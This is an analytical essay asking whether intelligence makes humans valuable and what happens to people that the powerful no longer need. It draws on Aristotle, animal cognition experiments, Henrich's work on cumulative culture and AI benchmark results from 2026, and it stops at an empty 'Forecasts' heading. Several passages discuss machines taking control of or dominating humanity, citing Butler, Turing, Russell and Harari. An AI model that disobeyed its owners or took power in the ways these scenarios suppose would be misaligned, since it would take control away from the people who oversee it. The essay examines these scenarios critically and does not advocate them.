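# Is intelligence what makes humans valuable, and what happens to those the powerful no longer need?

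## What is the argument, and what does it mean by value?

Ask what makes human beings special, and a common answer is their intelligence. Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, has turned that old compliment into a worry. If humans matter because they are clever, and engineers can build something cleverer, then humans may cease to matter, and powerful groups have a poor record with people they had no use for. The reasoning turns up in newspaper columns, think-tank essays and popular history, usually in a few sentences and seldom with all its premises on view. Written out, it has five steps:

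1. Intelligence sets humans apart from other animals.
2. Human value rests on that intelligence.
3. Machines can surpass human intelligence.
4. The more capable party will dominate, or its owners will.
5. Dominant parties have treated badly those they no longer needed, and humans should expect the same.

A dominant party is whoever can decide another's fate without needing that other's consent.

*Artificial intelligence and the future of humanity* (2023), an essay in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian security think tank, contains most of the list. The writer starts from humanity's "effective monopoly on intelligence" and sees no barrier in principle to building a machine that would break it. He or she then cites the remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Near the end,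 the writer adds Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's speculation that AI might treat people like pets. Pets are often treated well, but the writer does not examine how dominant parties have behaved in the past.

Some of these words need definitions before anyone can test the steps. Intelligence can provisionally mean the ability to reach goals in many settings. A chess program has little of it, because it reaches one kind of goal in one setting. This definition leaves out consciousness, a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed on the website Edge in 2015. Harari thought that armies and economies need intelligence but not consciousness, so a machine that feels nothing can still replace a person.

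Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The Strategist uses a more demanding definition of AGI, an AI that could do anything humans can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims at "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as Drago and Laine quote it in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still be a poor friend or neighbour, because the definition covers only work that somebody would pay for, which is only one way humans can be valuable.

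### Three senses of "value"

A heart surgeon retires because her hands have begun to shake. For decades she could repair valves that most of her colleagues would not attempt. That was a distinctive capacity, an ability that sets its owner apart. The five steps apply the same idea to a whole species. Her hospital paid her because it wanted valves repaired. Usefulness here means what a being is worth to someone else as a means to their ends, whether as a worker, soldier, taxpayer or companion. The tremor ended both her distinctive capacity and her usefulness as a surgeon. But an ambulance still has to come if she collapses, and nobody may take her kidneys for a younger patient. Moral worth is what others owe her for her own sake, whether or not she is useful, and retiring has not changed that.

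Now suppose that her hands are steady, but the hospital buys a machine that repairs valves better and for less. She loses her job although nothing about her has changed, because usefulness depends on the alternatives available to whoever wants the job done. In Kahneman and Harari's conversation, the example is a taxi driver, who can do countless things that a self-driving car cannot, but whose passengers pay only for the driving. People can lose their usefulness to machines that lack many human abilities. The economist Wassily Leontief compared this to horses losing their usefulness to tractors, which could not do everything a horse does.

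An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. The five steps are not valid if "value" changes meaning between them. Suppose intelligence makes humans valuable in the sense that it sets them apart, and machines then surpass human intelligence. Humans would lose that distinction, but they might still be useful, since employers hire many people who are not the best at what they do. Nothing would follow about their moral worth. The surgeon is the counterexample, because it is still wrong to rob her after a machine has outdone her and her employer has let her go.

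The conclusion about moral worth requires another premise, for instance that we owe consideration only to the most intelligent kind of being around, or only to beings that are useful. Few people would accept either premise if it were stated explicitly. Even a philosopher who bases moral worth on intelligence may mean that it depends on being intelligent, not on being the most intelligent, and the arrival of a smarter machine doesn't make humans any less intelligent.

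The slide between usefulness and moral worth is easy to find in print. An April 2017 column in the New Statesman, written after a Google program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, expresses the hope that the machine will help people preserve "the value of individuals who have no contribution to make". The phrase contradicts itself if value means usefulness, and if value means moral worth, a lack of contribution never threatened it. Harari told Kahneman that in the twentieth century every human being had value "simply because he or she is a human being", while also tracing that value to the trenches and the factory. These are different reasons for valuing someone, because a soldier who lost his legs would lose most of his usefulness to the army but would still have value as a human being.

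The best-known example is the "useless class", a phrase that Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, applies to unemployable people without "any economic, political or even artistic value". He thinks technology will probably make it possible to feed them, and that they may fill their days with drugs and computer games. He asks what is "so sacred about useless bums who pass their days devouring artificial experiences". This is a plain non sequitur as an argument about what others owe these people, and it reads better as a forecast of what others will come to believe. The Philippine Star's *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019), a column on his book *Homo Deus*, presents it as a forecast that belief in the unique value of each person may become obsolete, because economic and political systems will stop attaching much value to people they have no use for.

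The philosopher Sasha Mudd, writing in Prospect, criticises a related confusion she calls "a merely instrumental view of intelligence". She argues that people value AI for its outputs but rightly value human learning apart from what it produces, because the effort of learning forms character and makes people free. If she is right, a machine with better answers does not make human thought pointless. But her argument concerns what intelligence is worth to the person who uses it, and it gives an employer no reason to keep paying that person.

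### A version that needs no claim about moral worth

The argument is stronger without the claim about human worth. It then concerns only conduct. People with power over others generally treat them according to how useful they are, unless something restrains the powerful, such as law, the threat of revolt, affection or conscience. If AI ends the need for most people's work, their decent treatment will depend on those restraints alone. Someone who believes that every human being has full moral worth, and always will, can still find this alarming, because people with full moral worth have suffered appalling treatment before.

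Harari's most concrete example is medicine. He told Kahneman that twentieth-century states had unusual reasons to spread vaccines and antibiotics to everyone, because mass armies and mass industry needed healthy soldiers and workers. Once most people lose their military and economic value, he suggested, "medicine will follow", though he added that this was not a prophecy. Kahneman replied that people without work can still kill. Harari answered that superfluous people have no power, that medieval peasant revolts all failed, and that the strength of the masses depended on conditions particular to the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Smith (2016), in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reports the same idea from one of Harari's talks, that people who lose economic power also lose political power.

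"All failed" is a sweeping claim about several centuries of revolts. But the exchange shows that being needed helps people restrain the powerful. A workforce that an employer needs can strike, and an army that a king needs can refuse to march. When the powerful no longer need people, they have less reason to treat them well, and those people have fewer ways to insist on it.

The generalisation applies "unless something else restrains the powerful", and that clause can excuse any failure. If a group of no use to the powerful did well anyway, a defender can always find some restraint afterwards and credit it with the result. To make the claim worth testing, its defenders would have to name the restraints in advance, or compare cases in which usefulness fell while the law and the distribution of power stayed much the same. Being useful also protects people less than the generalisation suggests.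 Slave owners badly needed their slaves, which gave them a reason to keep slaves alive and fit for work, but that can fall far short of treating them well.

### Machines or their owners

Harari mentions two candidates for the dominant party. Wealth and power might become concentrated in a tiny elite that owns the algorithms, or the algorithms might themselves become owners. The law already treats corporations as persons that can hold property and go to court, so Harari sees no reason why an algorithm could not one day own a transport empire or a venture-capital fund without answering to any human.

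These dangers rest on opposite assumptions. The owners dominate if AI systems reliably obey them, whereas the machines dominate if they disobey or if people have handed over so much that nobody can give orders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the second danger by comparing humanity with gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer relative. Measures that reduce one danger can increase the other, because tighter control over AI also gives more power to whoever controls it. The dominant parties would also have different needs. An owner with obedient machines might need no workers, but he would still be a person living among other people. A machine without a master might at first need people to keep the power stations running, but it need not otherwise resemble them.

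Both versions come from the English writer Samuel Butler and are more than 150 years old. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863, Butler asked what creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were already building it. He predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler, who was at least half joking, expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He saw that this arrangement would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and that human inventors were working towards that. He recommended destroying every machine immediately.

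His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has more or less taken this advice. The novel contains a treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, whose fictional author reports that some of his countrymen are less worried than he is. They think nobody need fear for man's happiness "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". He rejects this view, mostly because he cannot bear the thought of his race being surpassed. But he also observes that a man who neglects machinery already falls behind in the race of competition, lives in discomfort and perhaps dies. Since that man's competitors are other people, this can happen even if the machines have no malice, or no mind at all.

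A rival author in the novel answers that machines are merely extra limbs kept outside the body. He classifies people by horse-power, concludes that only millionaires have a full set of limbs, and explains the deference of the poor as the natural respect of lower animals for higher ones. He says people have always felt that "those who are worth most are the worthiest". Butler is joking about the slide from one sense of value, wealth, to another, merit.

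The mathematician Alan Turing took up the machine version in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester (Turing, 1951). He expected intellectuals to resist thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He supposed that such machines would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people would have to expect the machines to take control, in the way *Erewhon* describes. His prediction leaves open how the machines would behave once in charge.

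Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the argument about AI's owners, in which states and companies lose their incentive to care about regular people once AGI can do the work. They deny that this is inevitable, and propose technology that keeps people economically relevant and stronger democratic institutions to restrain the powerful.

Harari has lately talked more about the machines. In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he said that finance controls the lives of cows and chickens that don't know it exists, and predicted that humans would be in a similar position in about ten years. In Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, from October, he calls this condition "collective dementia". He also says there that humans took over the planet by building institutions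 in which millions could cooperate, rather than by being individually cleverer than other animals. That is a problem for any version of the argument that starts from individual intelligence. The comparison with cows shows what it is like to live under a power one cannot understand, but it offers no evidence about what happens to those whom nobody needs, because farmers find cows extremely useful.

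The headline of The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) attributes to him the words "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human." Every dominant party in the historical record has been human, so whatever that record shows about discarded workers or neglected citizens applies directly to the owners of AI. It applies to the machines only by analogy, and they might treat people better or worse than powerful humans have.

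## Is intelligence what sets humans apart?

Aristotle joined the first two steps of the argument in the fourth century BC, in a passage that philosophers call the function argument. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks what a good human life consists in. A flute-player or a sculptor does well by doing his own work well, and the eye, the hand and the foot each have their work too, so Aristotle supposes that a human being as a whole must have some. He calls this work *ergon*, usually translated as "function", and identifies it by elimination. He rules out feeding and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. That leaves a life of action guided by reason. He concludes that the human good is rational activity done well, in accordance with virtue and over a complete life, since a short time is not enough.

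This conclusion is about what makes a life go well for the person living it, not about usefulness or moral worth. Aristotle also held that some people's lack of reason justified enslaving them, but he argued for that elsewhere, in the *Politics*.

Many traits are unique to humans without being good. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this point in 1972, and lecture notes from Pomona College list some of his examples. One is that humans have sex regardless of season, which nobody treats as a basis for ethics. Other uniquely human traits serve good and bad purposes equally, and intelligence is surely one of them, since a poisoner needs it as much as a doctor does. Williams also thought that being helplessly in love was as distinctively human as rationally approving of someone's character, so it is unclear why reason should come first.

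In *Aristotle's Function Argument*, Korsgaard (2008) defends Aristotle by reading "function" as how a thing does what it does, rather than as its purpose. Humans do things by making rational choices, which express their own ideas of what is worth doing for the sake of what. On this reading, reason differs from other human peculiarities because it changes how people do everything else, including eating and falling in love. This is a good reply, but it makes uniqueness less important, because if reason matters for how it shapes a whole life, it would matter just as much if dolphins had it too.

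Whether a more intelligent machine could take away the human function depends on how "function" is defined. In the *Republic*, Plato defines a thing's function as what it alone can do, or what it can do better than anything else. By that definition, a pruning knife, one of his examples, would lose its function if someone invented a better pruning tool, and humans would lose theirs to a machine that reasoned better. Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, argues that Aristotle instead meant by *ergon* (function) the end for the sake of which a thing exists as the kind of thing it is. A shoemaker's *ergon* is a shoe, even if another shoemaker makes better ones.

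Aristotle believed that the gods were superior thinkers who contemplated without interruption. This has troubled scholars because he also treats contemplation as peculiar to humans. Kraut (1979), in *The Peculiar Function of Human Beings*, takes "peculiar" to mean not shared with lower forms of life, which leaves the gods out of the comparison. *Aristotle on Divine and Human Contemplation* rejects this as ad hoc and proposes that gods and humans engage in two different activities that share a name. On either reading, Aristotle thought people were happy to the extent that their own thinking resembled the gods', and he did not conclude that the existence of better thinkers made human thinking worthless.

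### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

The function argument also has a factual premise, that humans are the only animals with reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics* calls this the biological fact Aristotle relies on. Biologists can test something close to it by giving humans and other animals the same problems.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, too young to have been to school or learned to read. The tests took about five hours and covered both physical and social skills. The physical tests included tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities is larger, and using a stick as a tool. The social tests included following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching a demonstration. On the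 physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children averaged 74 per cent, about twice the score of either ape.

The children outperformed the apes only on the social tasks, which suggests that humans aren't simply cleverer all round. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special set of social skills, which appear early and let children absorb the knowledge of the group around them. The design leaves some room for doubt, because only the children were tested by their own species, and they could already talk. Toddlers are also a poor guide to how well adults reason. An adult engineer understands bridges in a way no chimpanzee does, although much of that understanding came from teachers and books.

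Other animals complicate the result further. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys' scores largely matched those of the apes, despite their smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens. These abilities may depend little on brain size, or the tests may be too coarse to detect the differences. The social gap may also be narrower than the scores suggest. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees look in anticipation towards where another individual wrongly believes an object to be, which researchers once thought only humans could do.

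A chimpanzee has even beaten university students at a memory task, though he had practised far more than they had. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University scattered numerals across a touchscreen, hid them behind white squares and had their subjects touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time and the students about 40 per cent. Silberberg and Kearns in 2009, and Cook and Wilson in 2010, gave a few human volunteers extended practice, and the volunteers caught up with him. The original result still sometimes appears without this correction. *A Circuit Model for Working Memory*, a 2022 paper on modelling the brain, compares the chimpanzee with humans and notes that the researchers had trained him, but leaves out the later studies.

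*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* identifies another way such scores can mislead. Chimpanzees made more mistakes as the number of numerals rose, even when the numerals stayed visible, so poor memory could not explain all of the extra mistakes.

### Knowledge that accumulates

Cumulative culture may also set humans apart. It is knowledge that each generation inherits, improves and passes on, so that it exceeds what any individual could invent. Psychologists compare it to a ratchet because the improvements are seldom lost. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, studied this process on a small scale. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages, each releasing a better reward than the one before. Solving it required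 opening doors, pushing buttons and turning a dial.

After 30 hours, one of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and after 53 hours, no capuchin had. The children had only two and a half hours, but the researchers found evidence of cumulative learning in five of their eight groups. The children who got furthest tended to be those who were taught, copied others and benefited from their generosity. The successful chimpanzee's solution did not spread. The researchers also trained chimpanzees to demonstrate the solution, but CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers* reports that this did not seem to help the others.

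However, the experiment had no control to test whether a child could solve the box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a later study that Dean worked on, reports that children can reach the final stage without social support. The box therefore cannot show that children build up knowledge beyond the reach of any one child, though the difference in speed between the species remains. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner also wondered whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy.

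Chimpanzees have since done better. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) left a puzzle box with two groups totaling 66 chimpanzees for three months, and none solved it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to solve it. In the wild, some chimpanzees crack nuts with hammers and extract honey from underground nests. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that such techniques built up over generations. Boesch inferred this from differences between groups living today, since no one had observed the techniques building up.

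Human children do not always stick with a better method either. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, taught American children an inefficient way to open a box and then showed them a better one. Most switched, unlike chimpanzees in earlier work, but 85 per cent of those who switched went back to the worse method at least once. The difference between the species looks like one of degree, but it is enormous, since chimpanzees have developed nothing close to a sewing machine, let alone a vaccine.

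### What a rival would have to surpass

To displace humans, a rival would need to match whatever made them dominant over other animals. If that was individual reasoning, the rival's task is fairly simple. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people prosper by working out cause and effect. A hunter can devise a new trap in an afternoon, but his prey need many generations to evolve a defence. Pinker also credits language and cooperation, but to the extent that reasoning explains human dominance, a machine that reasoned better than any person would have the decisive advantage. The first three steps of the argument depend on this view.

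A related theory holds that human brains grew because people had to outwit one another. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* compares this with the theory that they grew because people had to learn from one another, and notes that either theory must explain why brains tripled in size even though this made childbirth harder. If the first theory is right, a rival would be dangerous if it were good at manipulating others, whether or not it was good at engineering.

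Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, thinks cooperation is the main thing that sets humans apart. He thinks humans have an unusual ability to share intentions, meaning that two people can form a joint goal, each knowing that the other has it too. In a 2006 experiment by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, an adult played cooperative games with small children and with young chimpanzees, then suddenly stopped. The children tried to get their partner to start again. The chimpanzees did not, although they could be skilful at the tasks. If Tomasello is right, a rival to humans would have to do more than out-think individuals, because it would face armies, firms and governments. It might beat them with teams of its own, or by persuading people to cooperate with it. Harari's remark that humans took over the planet through institutions fits this explanation.

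The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of humans' success to cumulative culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he considers explorers stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers copied them. They apparently missed the steps that make nardoo safe, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

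Sir John Franklin's expedition met a similar end in the Arctic. Its two ships got trapped in ice near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit had raised families for generations. Half a century later, Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and returned home. Franklin's men were as intelligent as Amundsen's, but they did not know how to hunt seals through ice or build a snow house, and could not work it all out in time.

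Henrich chose cases that ended badly, and ignorance was not the only thing that killed these men. More than a hundred of Franklin's crew came ashore together, many probably ill, and even skilled hunters would have struggled to feed so many. The people who invented the Inuit techniques also presumably reasoned about what they were doing. Still, the cases are hard to explain if raw individual intelligence is the key to human survival. Whether abilities such as teaching came before cumulative culture is also an open question. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* contrasts the view of Dean and colleagues, that such abilities made cumulative culture possible, with the possibility that a growing stock of knowledge made teaching worthwhile.

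Henrich's account implies that a machine rivaling humans would have to exceed more knowledge than any single person holds. But that knowledge can be passed to newcomers, and an AI system trained on human writing starts with a large share of it, without repeating the centuries of trial and error that produced it. It would still miss knowledge that people pass on by showing, as the Yandruwandha did with nardoo. It would also need to add to what it learned and pass on its additions, as Turing's machines would do when they talked to one another to sharpen their wits.

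### Redrawing the boundary

People adjust their idea of what is essentially human when a new rival appears, as Santoro and Monin (2023) showed in five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, which include having a personality, being moral and feeling love, are distinctive of humans. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), 200 respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly so on the shared ones.

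About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. Further studies tested whether this happened because participants were treating a non-human thing as human or guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

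Santoro and Monin had expected participants to downgrade logic and language as well, but they did not. Participants still counted reason among the traits that make us human, and gave more weight to traits they thought machines lacked. Some of this may be defensive, and Monin points to the familiar response that each new machine achievement is "not real intelligence". But some of it is a normal result of comparison. Aristotle compared humans with oxen, so reason stood out. Compared with software, the same humans stand out for love or a sense of humour. Because a list of distinctive traits depends on what humans are compared with, it is an unstable basis for any value that is supposed to last.

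In the experiments, people gave ratings soon after reading a short text, so the results don't show that people then treat one another differently. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin say they collected the data before ChatGPT became widely known. They wonder whether regular users of AI still feel threatened, and what people will do as AI comes to share more of the traits considered distinctively human.

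In 2025 the public still attributed very little feeling to AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including AI systems, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They were more willing to attribute moral responsibility to AI, although morality is on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctively human attributes. They held a self-driving Tesla as responsible for the harm it causes as they would a chimpanzee.

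## Can machines surpass human intelligence?

The argument that machines can surpass human intelligence starts with the brain, a physical organ that runs on roughly 20 watts. If the brain thinks by physical means, other physical things might think too, and do it better. The brain's size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and the body has to supply the brain with energy. These limits have little to do with the limits of thought, and engineers can ignore both when they build machines.

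Speed and numbers also favour machines. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, predicts that AI systems will run orders of magnitude faster than nervous systems and soon outnumber people. Copying may matter even more. A surgeon trains for many years and her skill dies with her, but a technician can copy a trained program onto a thousand computers.

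Alan Turing answered the main objections in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that engineers might build one that learned like a child. Another objection drew on Kurt Gödel's work in logic, which implies that any given machine must fail to answer certain questions. Turing pointed out that nobody had shown people to be free of such limits, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted every machine. The philosopher John Searle later argued that a machine could give the right answers without understanding them. He may be right, but such a machine could still replace workers or win a war.

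Some computer scientists have said that superhuman machines are probably impossible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell asks what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. Such evidence is hard to imagine. But travel to other stars is also possible in principle, and we can't infer from possibility alone how much superhuman machines would cost or when they would be built.

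The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, offered a reason to expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is.

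There is now some evidence about the beginning of this loop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. The researchers were also using AI mainly as an assistant, whereas Good's machine worked alone.

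### What "surpass" could mean

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the idea of intelligence as reaching goals in many settings a mathematical form, a single sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that could generate the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could generate, and simpler ones get more weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about a millionth.

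On this measure, a machine surpasses humans when its total is higher. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. A machine could get a higher total than humans by excelling in many simple, abstract environments while failing in the few that resemble a hospital or a parliament.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, thinks performance alone doesn't measure intelligence, because a programmer can make a system skilled at almost any one task with enough training data. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. By this definition, someone who plays a new card game decently after one evening is more intelligent than a program that plays it perfectly after ten million hands,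 even though the program would rank higher on performance alone.

The writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell replies that by this reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, which he thinks probably have better short-term memory. That does not help chimpanzees, who survive because people let them. The memory example looks weaker now that trained volunteers have matched the chimpanzee Ayumu, but the nutcracker, a bird that remembers where it hid thousands of seeds, would serve as well. Humans came to dominate both animals by being better at the abilities that mattered for dominance, without being better at everything.

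A weaker version of Kelly's point still holds, because a machine can be brilliant at some tasks and inept at others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes an OpenAI model from November 2026 that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Test scores also don't reliably show how far ahead a machine is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can usually rank them but lack a unit like the degree Celsius, so a gain of ten points might be trivial or enormous.

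### Test results in late 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from experts. A typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of Tier 4, the hardest set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of the same name had solved 98 per cent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning so easy for the best models that it can't distinguish between them.

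These percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. That access did not visibly help GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those OpenAI could not see.

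FrontierMath problems have known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) instead tested models on 68 important problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems, and four other leading models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, for more than $220,000 of computing.

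Writing in Lean makes the task harder, sometimes far harder. An 18-page AI proof of another Erdős conjecture became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Few mathematicians ever solve a problem of this standard, so even two out of 68 is extraordinary compared with what one person can do. To replace the world's mathematicians, AI would still have 63 problems to solve on this list alone.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. Humans can solve all of them, but the best AI model at launch scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

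The gap comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it has written for itself. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game with these features, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past level one.

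The harness with more memory is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because every model gets the same one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The proper comparison is with Astra's score on that same harness, which was 62.7 per cent.

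ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they took to finish each level. With the extra memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. But the count begins when the game does, so it leaves out the enormous amount of training the model has already had. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim Astra has reached it. The games are small and closed, with fixed rules, unlike most of life.

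### From tests to work

METR's best-known measure is closer to ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. It may finish them in minutes, and it cannot necessarily work unsupervised for two hours.

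METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated models' time horizons, meaning the length of task at which a model fails half the time. The horizon was three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, from 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. Measuring a horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them.

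METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled their November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

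Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found much the same in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and companies have released stronger models since. But the agents failed at the part of research that a computer cannot mark, which is also where developers find it hardest to train models.

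Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applies this to whole companies. He argues that data from OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. This is compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, since the index behind that finding also relies on tasks that are easy to check. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scored 12 per cent on their new benchmark of lucrative work such as chip design, law and finance. Scores may not stay that low, since those on ARC-AGI-3 were also low six months before Astra.

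### Forecasts

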